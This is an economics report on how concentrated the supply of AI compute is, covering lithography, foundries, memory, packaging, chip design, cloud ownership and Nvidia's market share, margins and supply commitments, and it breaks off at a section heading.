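# Single-firm control of AI computing supply, and whether it lasts

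## Who controls the supply of AI compute, and what stable control means

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips, called accelerators, that companies use to train and run AI models. Accelerators do the repetitive arithmetic of AI far faster than ordinary processors. A handful of companies design them, even fewer manufacture them, and five American firms own the data centres that hold most of the finished chips. The largest designer is Nvidia, an American company. It sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Across the whole company, 74.8% of revenue remained after production costs.

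How long one firm can control the supply of AI compute depends on the step of production and on what "control" means.

### From the lithography machine to the rented chip

A lithography machine projects the pattern of an accelerator's circuits onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, therefore puts ASML's share of this step at 100%.

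The machines go to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists its nearest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9% and 5.4%. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) reports that TSMC's full-year share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025. These percentages cover every kind of chip that foundries make, but accelerators need the most advanced production lines. Akimitsu puts 92% of that capacity in Taiwan, where TSMC is the only company that works at this level.

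A fast processor is little use if data reaches it slowly, so each accelerator carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only three companies supply it in volume. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the total is 101% because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). This is the least settled of all the steps. A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, according to a Korean news report, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). The bank UBS expects Samsung to ship slightly more HBM than SK hynix in 2027, 41% against 39%, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung poised to overtake SK hynix in HBM race*.

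Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one accelerator. TSMC leads here too, with a process it calls CoWoS. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of the packaging that current accelerators require at about 90%, based on 2025 figures.

Chip designers own none of these factories. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, with the chip company Broadcom. According to the research group Epoch AI, Google settles the overall architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Amazon has its Trainium chip, AMD sells graphics processors much as Nvidia does, and Huawei supplies the Chinese market. A customer who switches from Nvidia to Google changes designers but usually keeps the same manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) notes that TSMC makes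 the custom chips of all the large cloud companies it covers.

The finished accelerators go into data centres. The biggest data centre operators are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Most of them use part of their capacity and rent out the rest, competing with specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave. Any company that rents out AI compute is a compute provider. Akimitsu's table gives the three largest cloud companies 63% of cloud infrastructure revenue in 2025. That figure covers all cloud services, including ordinary storage and web hosting, so it is only a proxy for their share of the market in rented accelerators.

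Akimitsu measures concentration at several of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A lone seller scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, HBM 4,174 (about 3,900 on the newer shares above), advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. Concentration rises from cloud services back to chipmaking equipment. Chip design gets most of the public attention, but it is some way from being the most concentrated step.

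### What counts as Nvidia's share

Akimitsu's table also lists a single firm, which can only be Nvidia, as supplying 86% of AI accelerators. It attributes the figure to analyst estimates but does not name the companies whose sales make up the total. This is a serious omission because the share varies greatly depending on which companies are counted.

Nvidia's share of revenue depends on which products are counted. In quarters that ended between July and September 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion, Broadcom's AI chips $16.7 billion and AMD's data-centre business $8.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. A tracker that covers only graphics processors on open sale will compare Nvidia with AMD, while one that also covers custom chips will add Broadcom. Nvidia's data-centre revenue also includes the switches and cables that link chips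 together. Networking products brought in $14.8 billion, or about a fifth, of the $75.2 billion in data-centre revenue in the results that Fortune (2026) covered in May. The table shows Nvidia's share calculated each way and adds two measures that don't use revenue.

| What is counted | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue of Nvidia and AMD, mid-2026 | 91% |
| The same, plus Broadcom's AI chips | 78% |
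| The same, minus Nvidia's networking products | about 74% |
| Computing power shipped, April to June 2026 (Epoch AI, in Hindustan Times) | 62.5% |
| Leading AI developers' agreements for future compute (JPMorgan, in NDTV Profit) | 39% |

The revenue rows are rough. The three companies' quarters do not line up, and AMD's and Broadcom's figures also contain products other than accelerators.

A number near 86% could also come from dividing Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes networking, by the size of a market that excludes it. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) estimates that the market for AI processors and accelerator cards was worth $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the nearest quarter was about $51 billion, which would be 88% of that market. Excluding networking, which made up 15 to 20% of that revenue, lowers the share to between 71% and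 75%.

Epoch AI measures each chip designer's share of computing power rather than revenue, by estimating how many chips each designer ships and how much computing each chip can do. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. On this measure, Nvidia had 62.5% of the computing power shipped in April to June 2026, Google 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and Huawei 3.2%. Nvidia's share of computing power is lower than its share of revenue partly because its customers pay its full margin on every chip, whereas Google buys TPUs from Broadcom and does not charge itself a retail price.

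Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and most of their 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The unit reflects theoretical peak speed, so it misses differences in memory and software that affect how well a chip works in practice. The tally also leaves out the smaller custom-chip programmes at Microsoft and Meta. Even so, computing power is a better guide than revenue to who supplies the AI industry, because training a model depends on the operations chips perform, though revenue better shows who collects the profit.

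NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports JPMorgan's estimate that Nvidia has a 39% share of contracts for future capacity, counting only those of leading AI developers. The comparable share in 2023 to 2025 was above 80%. Of these figures, the 39% is the strongest sign that Nvidia's hold may loosen, but it is also the furthest from a count of chips delivered.

### Designing chips and owning them

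Nvidia sells most of its chips outright, so their owners decide who may use them. The ranking of owners is very different from the ranking of chip designers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of these. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

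By Epoch AI's count, the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are also Nvidia's main customers, and bought $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the October quarter. Two of them, Google and Amazon, compete with Nvidia using their own chips.

A company can be among the largest users of AI compute while owning very little of it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used perhaps 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and rented nearly all of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its rival Anthropic also relies mainly on rented capacity, and has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing at data centres belonging to xAI, another AI developer. Such companies depend on chip designers' decisions about who gets new chips and on owners' decisions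 about who gets time on the chips already installed.

### Monopoly, monopsony, rent and the Lerner index

A monopoly is a market with one seller. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and three customers each need one. It is worth $40,000 to the first, $30,000 to the second and $15,000 to the third. Competing sellers would push the price down to about $10,000, and all three would buy. A lone seller that must charge everyone the same price earns the most at $30,000, where it sells two chips for a total profit of $40,000. Its profit would be $30,000 at a price of $40,000, and $15,000 at a price of $15,000. The third customer therefore goes without, even though the chip is worth more to them than it costs to make. Pure monopolies are rare. More often, a dominant firm faces a competitive fringe of smaller rivals that take its price as given and expand when that price is high.

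A monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer, the mirror image of a monopoly. Suppose a stack of memory is worth $500 to the only company that buys such stacks, and three suppliers can make one each, at costs of $200, $300 and $450. If the buyer must pay everyone the same price, it does best to offer $300. It then gets two stacks and gains $400, whereas at $450 it would get all three but gain only $150. The $200 difference between what a stack is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays is called the markdown. Several competing buyers would bid the price up towards $500. A market with a few large buyers is an oligopsony, which is closer to the position of the hyperscalers. Nvidia is a very large buyer as well as a large seller. Its commitments to purchase supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026.

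In economics, rent is income above what a supplier needs to keep producing. If $10,000 covers all the chip seller's costs, including an ordinary return on its investment, it earns a rent of $20,000 on each chip it sells for $30,000. A supplier can earn rent without a monopoly. The memory maker whose costs are $200 earns a rent of $100 when it sells at $300, because the buyer also needs a supplier with higher costs. Rent-seeking means spending effort or money to win or keep such income through politics, law or privilege, without producing anything more.

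The Lerner index measures a seller's market power. It is the price minus the marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), divided by the price:

L = (P − MC) / P

Under perfect competition, price equals marginal cost, so the index is zero. For the monopolist above, it is (30,000 − 10,000) / 30,000, or 0.67. A profit-maximizing seller's index equals 1/ε, where ε is the percentage of sales it would lose by raising its price 1%. A seller with an index of 0.75 would therefore lose about 1.3% of its sales if it raised its price 1%. If buyers had a close substitute, the same increase would lose the seller far more sales, and the index would be lower.

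Nvidia's real index is high. Epoch AI estimates that the B200, a chip Nvidia launched in late 2024, costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's then chief executive put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. Even at the lower price, the index is 0.79. The company's gross margin of 74.8% is a rough substitute for the index across all its products. Both numbers overstate Nvidia's rent, because the margin also has to cover the large cost of designing a new generation of chips before the first one ships.

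### Three tests of stable control

Control is stable if, over a stated number of years, a firm keeps its market share, its profit margin, and its power to decide who gets supplied.

A claim that control is stable needs to state the number of years it covers, because this market grows so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A company that began that year with a quarter of the stock and bought nothing would have ended it with about 8%. Nvidia has supplied at least 58% of the computing power shipped in each of the six quarters since the start of 2025. This rules out a sudden collapse during that period, but it is weak evidence about the next ten years.

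A firm's market share and profit margin don't always move together. SK hynix had record earnings in the second quarter of 2026 and more than tripled its revenue in a year, yet its share of the overall market for DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM, fell from 39% to 26%. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) attributes the drop in share largely to a surge in the price of ordinary memory, which makes up more of its rivals' sales. Conversely, a firm that halves its price to keep rivals out may keep every customer but lose most of its profit.

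Nvidia has so far maintained its profit margin. In the summer of 2026, some of its biggest customers learned that servers containing its chips would cost over 15% more in many cases, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026). Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the spring and 74.8% in the autumn.

The power to exclude is harder to measure, because it shows in which customers wait, pay more or get nothing. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces this power to many companies' dependence on a few for a scarce input, which lets those few set the terms of access and limit entry. A supplier can have this power without charging a high price. Akimitsu explains this using the share of a product's cost that an input accounts for. If the input is 1% of the cost, doubling its price makes the product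 about 1% more expensive, which buyers will hardly notice, but withholding it stops production. A supplier may therefore have a great deal of power over its customers that its accounts don't reveal, because its margin is modest.

A firm can also have a high market share and profit margin while someone else decides who can buy its products. US export controls bar Nvidia's most advanced chips from China, and Nvidia assumes no data-centre chip revenue from that country in its latest sales forecast. Nvidia therefore fails the test of exclusion in China, because the US government decides who is excluded. Who makes such choices inside the firm is a separate question, and it has been a current issue at Nvidia since its co-founder, Jensen Huang, left as chief executive in November 2026.

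There are three main views on whether Nvidia's control will last. The first is that it will, because familiar software, long-term supply contracts and scale make each new generation of its chips easier to sell than a rival's. The second is that it will erode, because a 75% margin gives competitors and large customers a strong reason to design their own chips. The third is that control will persist but move to whichever step of the supply chain has the least spare capacity, such as memory or packaging.

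## The case that a leading firm's control lasts

A leading firm usually has more to lose from a rival's entry than the rival has to gain. *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) bases the best-known argument for lasting control on this difference. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but if a rival enters, each firm earns 35. The rival needs one thing to enter, such as a patent, and both firms bid for it. Entry would cost the monopolist 65, so it will bid up to 65, while the rival will bid at most 35. The monopolist wins with a bid just above 35 and keeps about 65 of its 100.

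The argument works only if competition shrinks the total profit, here from 100 to 70. If the rival brought in so many new customers that each firm earned 60, the monopolist would bid no more than 40 and the rival would outbid it. AI compute is close to this second case as long as demand exceeds supply, because a chip that AMD sells does not take a sale from Nvidia. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) notes that alternative chips could expand the market in these conditions without damaging Nvidia. But rival designers need the same memory and packaging as Nvidia, so during a shortage Nvidia's reason to pre-empt them is to secure those inputs rather than to protect its sales.

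### Uncertain breakthroughs and repeated purchases

Jennifer Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, dropped the assumption that a firm can simply buy the innovation. In her model, research spending makes an early breakthrough more likely but does not guarantee one. Suppose a breakthrough is so large that whichever firm wins takes the whole market and earns 120 a year, while the loser earns nothing. The monopolist earns 100 a year until one of them wins, so it has less reason to hurry. It spends less on research than the challenger and is less likely to win. Smaller improvements, which leave the old product on sale, can still favour the monopolist.

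Nvidia has not behaved like an unhurried monopolist. Its operating expenses rose 55% in a year, to $8.4 billion in the July 2026 quarter, according to Nvidia (2026). It also replaces its best-selling product every year. Jensen Huang listed the next generations in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Jensen Huang*: Vera Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. (Huang was back as chief executive by 4 December 2026, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman report in *No Red Flags* (2026).)

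An incumbent can also wait for someone else's research to succeed and then buy the result. Groq, a start-up, designed chips that generate a model's answers unusually fast. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, in a deal that CNBC reported at $20 billion. By August 2026 Nvidia had a Groq-based system in full production. Once a breakthrough is for sale, firms are again bidding as in Gilbert and Newbery's auction, which the incumbent tends to win. The incumbent can't buy a breakthrough if its owner doesn't want to sell, as with Google and its TPU.

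Tracy Lewis (1983) and Kala Krishna (1993) raised a different objection. Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist has to buy off only one threat, but new production capacity keeps coming onto the market, and a rival could enter by buying any new block of it. In the example above, buying one block for 35 leaves the monopolist with 65, which is more than the 35 it would earn after entry. Buying two blocks leaves it with only 30, so it would do better to let the rival in. Because buying one block doesn't keep the rival out unless the monopolist also buys the second, it buys neither.

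This objection is strong against a firm that leaves the capacity it buys idle, but weaker against one that can use it. If Nvidia turns every memory stack it orders into a product that sells at a profit, keeping that stack from a rival costs it nothing extra. So the objection's strength depends on whether Nvidia is ordering more than it needs.

### Buying scarce inputs in advance

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a leading firm can profit by making its competitors' production more expensive. Unlike in a price war, it does not have to sell at a loss or drive them out. Suppose the leader has a long-term contract for memory at $3,000 per accelerator and buys so much that its rivals must pay $6,000. The rivals raise their prices, so the leader can charge $2,000 more without losing customers. If the extra contracts cost it $500 per accelerator, it gains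 $1,500 on each one. The strategy is profitable whenever the leader's price rises by more than its own average cost.

Nvidia's advance orders have grown far faster than its sales. When these orders totaled $11.15 billion, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis was already praising Nvidia's willingness to place orders it could not cancel. By October 2025 the total was $50.3 billion, according to an online summary of its quarterly filing, *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*. Tom's Hardware gives the totals for the last three quarters.

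| Quarter ended | Revenue | Gross margin | Supply commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | $50.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | $390 billion |

Memory accounts for most of the recent growth. In the July quarter alone, Nvidia committed to buying up to $160 billion of it, partly under a supply agreement with SK hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). Micron put the entire HBM market at $35 billion in 2025, a figure Epoch AI uses in its supply estimates. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Nvidia also buys other kinds of memory and prices have risen steeply.

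On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said the orders were meant to secure the company's own production and described them as essential for building Vera Rubin systems that year and the next. Nvidia's forecasts are consistent with this explanation. Revenue for fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, should be about $424 billion. Nvidia expects 75% growth the year after, to roughly $740 billion, with a gross margin of 72 to 73%. Production costs in fiscal 2028 would then be about $204 billion, close to Nvidia's $203 billion in supply commitments for that year.

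The match is this close partly by luck, because production costs include items outside these contracts, and some parts bought in one year go into products sold in the next. Nvidia is also building up stock. It has $69 billion of commitments due by the end of January 2027, while that quarter's sales will cost it about $37 billion to produce. Even so, the orders are about as large as its own sales forecast requires, so they do not look like hoarding.

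A firm's orders can shut out rivals even if it doesn't intend to hoard. If the quantity of memory is fixed for the next year, a stack under contract to Nvidia is unavailable to AMD. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity for 2026, with Broadcom and AMD next in line. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* goes further, arguing that Nvidia's purchases effectively deny its rivals enough production capacity. The article's numbers call for some caution because it says, citing SemiAnalysis, that supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, whereas the next day Nvidia reported an increase of $111 billion.

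Some of Nvidia's money pays for capacity that would not otherwise exist, which suggests a weaker form of exclusion. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor. It also reports a plan to expand Nvidia's reserved capacity at Kinsus, which makes the boards beneath the chips, to more than 3.5 times its present size. Reserving a new production line takes nothing from AMD unless the line uses up equipment or materials that AMD's suppliers also need.

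The second is that suppliers also choose their customers. SemiAnalysis calls TSMC the "kingmaker" among companies competing for its 3-nanometre production lines. In 2026 TSMC has put AI customers as a group ahead of consumer electronics, so phone makers go short as well as Nvidia's direct competitors. Google's TPUs made up about a quarter of the computing power shipped in the second quarter of 2026, which would have been impossible if Nvidia had secured all the inputs.

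Salop and Scheffman's condition does not hold at the moment either, because Nvidia's costs have so far risen faster than its prices. Memory has become more expensive, and Nvidia is still filling orders that it accepted at its old prices. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71 to 72% in the quarter to January 2027 and to recover only slightly in the following year, once new prices take effect. Nvidia may still gain an advantage over its rivals if they pay even more for memory.

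The supply contracts also run for a limited time, with about 70% of the $390 billion falling due by January 2028 and 93% by January 2029. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in the supply chain lasts longer than two or three years, because manufacturers expand once they see the demand. If he is right, Nvidia must keep placing new orders to hold its place in the queue, much as Lewis and Krishna's monopolist must keep buying new capacity. Nvidia has an advantage in doing so because suppliers know that it can sell what they make, and so will build for it. A smaller chip designer could be a riskier customer even if it offered the same price for memory.

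Large orders become a burden if sales fall short. In the April 2025 quarter the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase obligations. A 10% surplus on its current commitments would leave it with $39 billion of parts it didn't need. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang had apparently begun to doubt whether the strategy was sustainable before he left in November.

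### Software and the cost of switching

CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, a set of tools and ready-made code for running calculations on its chips. A company that moves to another designer's chips may have to rewrite its kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on the chip. It must then test everything again and retrain its staff. A rival therefore has to offer a discount large enough to cover the cost of switching.

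Most of the cost of switching is fixed, so it matters less to a bigger customer. If switching costs $50 million, a rival's chips would have to be 50% cheaper to make up for it at a company that spends $100 million on chips, but only 0.5% cheaper at one that spends $10 billion. CUDA should therefore deter small customers from switching much more than it deters Google or OpenAI.

Nvidia's sales are consistent with this. In the October 2026 quarter, its data-centre revenue from hyperscalers grew 71% in a year, while revenue from all other data-centre customers grew 195%, to $47.5 billion. Kress has described many of these other customers as having no interest in designing their own chips. But the group also includes larger buyers such as specialised AI clouds, or neoclouds, which rent some of their capacity to the hyperscalers.

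In their interview, Patel pressed Huang on the five hyperscalers that provide about 60% of Nvidia's revenue. These companies have the staff to write their own kernels, and AI is becoming good at this kind of programming because a computer can easily check the results. Huang replied that the hyperscalers rent most of their Nvidia chips to outside customers, who want hardware available in every cloud. He added that Nvidia's engineers often make an AI developer's programs run two or three times as fast. Patel answered that the outside customers who matter most are Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers, who could also make different chips work.

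The disagreement is about who uses the rented chips. Epoch AI found that leading AI developers did not yet use most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which favours Huang's view. If those developers' share grows, the software advantage will apply to less of the market.

Anthropic built its business mostly on Google's and Amazon's hardware, then agreed in November 2025 to use Nvidia's systems for the first time, starting with 1 gigawatt of capacity, measured by the electricity it draws (Nvidia, 2025). The deal was a success for Nvidia, but it also showed that a developer as large as Anthropic isn't tied to one designer's chips by the software it has written for them.

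The models themselves may create a deeper form of lock-in. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, argues that Nvidia's advantage comes from developers designing models and chips to suit each other, and was never really about CUDA. The Chinese developer DeepSeek shaped parts of its models around Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the models run poorly on TPUs. The same process can pull a developer away from Nvidia, and Patel notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models already suit different hardware.

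Open models, which anyone can download, strengthen Nvidia's position because they reach customers who will never write low-level chip code. Huang told investors in August 2026 that nearly all open models run on Nvidia chips. That week, Axios' *Nvidia almighty* (2026) described a reported $13 billion deal for Nvidia to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share such models. Owning the site would give Nvidia some influence over which chips a new model runs well on at release.

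### Selling the whole system

Bundling can keep out a rival that makes only one part of a system. Suppose Nvidia charges $30,000 for a processor, $8,000 for networking, and $33,000 for both. A customer who wants the processor will buy a rival's networking only if it costs less than $3,000. A bundle can have a similar effect without a discount if the parts work better together or the buyer lacks the skills to combine parts from different makers.

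Nvidia now sells complete racks that contain its own processors, memory connections and network switches. It says its potential revenue from each gigawatt of data-centre capacity has risen from about $18 billion with the Hopper generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Its share of spending has grown less, from roughly 60% to 67%, because the full cost of a gigawatt has also risen. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put that cost at $30 billion about five years ago and $60 billion now.

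Networking is the best test of the bundle, because buyers had a well-established alternative. Many in the industry expected Ethernet, an open standard, to undercut InfiniBand, the networking technology that Nvidia had acquired. Nvidia responded with its own Ethernet products (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and their sales grew 2.6-fold in the year to July 2026. Its total networking revenue grew 18% in the July quarter, the same rate as its data-centre business. Nvidia has kept its networking sales in step with its chip sales during a rapid expansion, which supports the case for bundling. This growth doesn't show whether customers preferred Nvidia's networking products or found it too awkward to buy networking elsewhere. Huang says that customers can still mix and match, and competition authorities have looked into the question.

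### Paying for customers' growth

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic relied on Google and Amazon early on because it needed billions of dollars from a supplier. He said the two companies provided the money in return for Anthropic's use of their compute, and that Nvidia could not do the same at the time. He called his failure to see the need a mistake. Nvidia has since invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers.

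Nvidia also lends its credit, most clearly to a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Nvidia's guarantee could reach $105 billion, and in return the site's 4.25 gigawatts will house only Nvidia equipment, with some exceptions, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). At $40 billion a gigawatt, equipping the site once would bring Nvidia about $170 billion in sales, and OpenAI could replace the equipment several times during the leases. No supply contract or software advantage gives Nvidia control for so long. Each building's guarantee begins only when the building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its 2029 fiscal year.

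Nvidia promises neoclouds that it will pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it. This makes lenders willing to finance the project, and Nvidia receives a share of the rental income above a set level. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) puts these commitments at $32 billion. Under an earlier arrangement, Nvidia will buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032. Neoclouds expect to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year before. Nvidia therefore has a growing group of customers that, unlike Google and Amazon, have no chips of their own to promote.

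Nvidia can favour such customers because it doesn't sell to the highest bidder. When a price stays below what buyers would pay, a queue forms, and the seller decides its order. Huang denies using the queue to build up particular companies and says Nvidia serves customers in the order they place purchase orders, unless a customer's data centre isn't ready. That exception leaves Nvidia some room for judgement, and a customer with Nvidia's financial backing is more likely to have a data centre ready.

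In *Nvidia underwrites its own demand, and that may be harder to copy*, Liang (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker considers this strategy a formidable barrier to competitors. Google and Amazon can match it, but few other chip designers could. The strategy's weakness is that if demand for AI fell, Nvidia would lose sales at the same time as its investments lost value and its guarantees came due. Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028 to come from AI developers that need its financial support. In November 2026 Kress stressed that guarantees lapse when projects miss their deadlines, and that the neocloud commitments apply only if the operators find their own financing. Nvidia had made no payments on its guarantees by then.

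### Economies of scale among AI developers

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), give a reason to expect concentration among the companies that use compute. Training a leading model requires heavy spending on compute before the first sale. A developer with more customers can spread that expense across them and afford a larger training run next time. Korinek and Vipra also warn that a vertically integrated company, which both owns compute and builds models, can favour its own models over those of competitors who rent compute from it.

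If this argument is right, a few developers will come to buy most AI compute, and only suppliers that can deliver at enormous scale will be able to serve them. That helps Nvidia against small start-ups. But a developer large enough to need several gigawatts can also spread the cost of designing its own chip over many units, as OpenAI is doing with a chip called Jalapeño. The argument therefore supports lasting concentration in compute more strongly than lasting control by Nvidia.

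### What a 75% margin can show

Nvidia's operating profit, the profit left after research and other running costs, was $77.5 billion in the October 2026 quarter, or 67% of revenue. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so design costs explain only a small part of that margin. Most of it is rent or a return on past investment.

Huang argues that a customer saves little by switching from Nvidia to custom chips, because the companies that help design those chips also earn high margins. He put their margins at 65% and Nvidia's at 70%. At those margins, a chip that costs $30 to make would sell for about $86 from a design partner and $100 from Nvidia, a saving of 14% before the customer pays for its own design team. The argument depends on his estimate of his competitors' margins, and a customer that did more of the design work itself could save more.

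A high margin measures Nvidia's power over its current customers, and it can change quickly for reasons unrelated to rivals' chips. The H20 charge reduced the margin to 60.5% in the April 2025 quarter, and it was back at 72.4% three months later (Nvidia, 2025).

The shortage makes the present margin especially hard to interpret. Customers have renewed leases on Nvidia's old Hopper chips at up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). When even old chips are scarce, a competitor with a better product but too few parts cannot force Nvidia to lower its prices. Nvidia's margin could therefore stay high even if its technical lead shrank. The price increases planned for fiscal 2028 will show how much customers are willing to pay during a shortage, which Nvidia expects to last until at least the end of that fiscal year,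 in January 2028. Its margin will not show how much pricing power it keeps when buyers have a choice until the shortage ends.

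## The case that high profits bring in rivals

The second view is that Nvidia's high margins will attract enough rivals to end its control of AI computing supply. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia charges about $100 for something that costs $25 to make. A rival with the same costs could charge $50 and still keep half of each sale as gross profit. On this view, how soon Nvidia loses control depends on how easily rivals can expand. Economists use the dominant-firm model to describe this.

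### How rivals limit a leader's margin

In the model, one large firm, the leader, sets the price. A competitive fringe sells as much as it profitably can at that price, and the leader serves the remaining customers. Suppose customers buy 100 chips a year, 80 from the leader and 20 from the fringe. If the leader raises its price by 1%, customers buy one fewer chip, and the fringe, which now earns more on each chip, makes 0.2 more. The leader loses 1.2 of its 80 sales, or 1.5%. A profit-maximizing seller's Lerner index is one divided by the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1%, which here is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

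The general formula needs three numbers. The leader's share of units sold is s. A 1% price rise cuts total demand by e% and raises the fringe's output by f%. Out of every 100 sales in the market, the leader then loses e because customers buy less and (1 − s)f because rivals sell more. Dividing the leader's share by these losses gives its index:

L = s / (e + (1 − s)f)

| Leader's share (s) | e | f | Lerner index | Price of a chip that costs $10,000 |
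|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | $30,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | $17,500 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 0.27 | $13,750 |

A fall in share from 80% to 60% hurts the leader in two ways, because the larger fringe takes more sales from it and those lost sales are a larger part of its smaller total. In the last row, the leader's share is the same as in the row above, but rivals can expand more easily, and that alone lowers the price further.

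A firm can therefore lead its market but have little power over price. The economist John Mayo and his co-authors applied this model to AT&T's interstate long-distance calls after the company's break-up in 1984. They combined AT&T's market share with estimates of e and f, and concluded that the company lacked significant market power.

For Nvidia, s is 0.625, its share of the computing power shipped in April to June 2026. With an index of 0.75, the formula gives e + 0.375f = 0.625/0.75, or about 0.83. If e is 0.5, f is about 0.9, so a 10% rise in Nvidia's price would bring only about 9% more chips from its rivals. These values fit a market in which customers barely cut back when prices rise and rivals can hardly expand at short notice. They also suggest that the margin could shrink quickly if rivals became able to expand. If f rose to 3 while e stayed at 0.5, Nvidia's index would drop to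 0.38 even with its share unchanged.

The calculation is rough. Gross margin is based on the average cost of everything Nvidia makes, whereas the Lerner index uses the cost of one more unit. These costs can differ widely during a shortage, because Nvidia would have to outbid other buyers for the memory in an extra accelerator. Shortages also raise margins whether or not the seller dominates its market. The formula assumes that the leader has chosen its most profitable price, yet Nvidia leaves some customers queuing. It also assumes that the "fringe" consists of small price-takers, but Google, its largest member, is neither small nor a price-taker. Using Nvidia's 78% share of revenue would allow an f of about 2.5 with the same e, although the model is defined in terms of unit share. Finally, f measures how strongly rivals' supply responds to price, not how fast it grows, so rivals can double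 their sales in a booming market while f stays low.

### Why a leader may let its share fall

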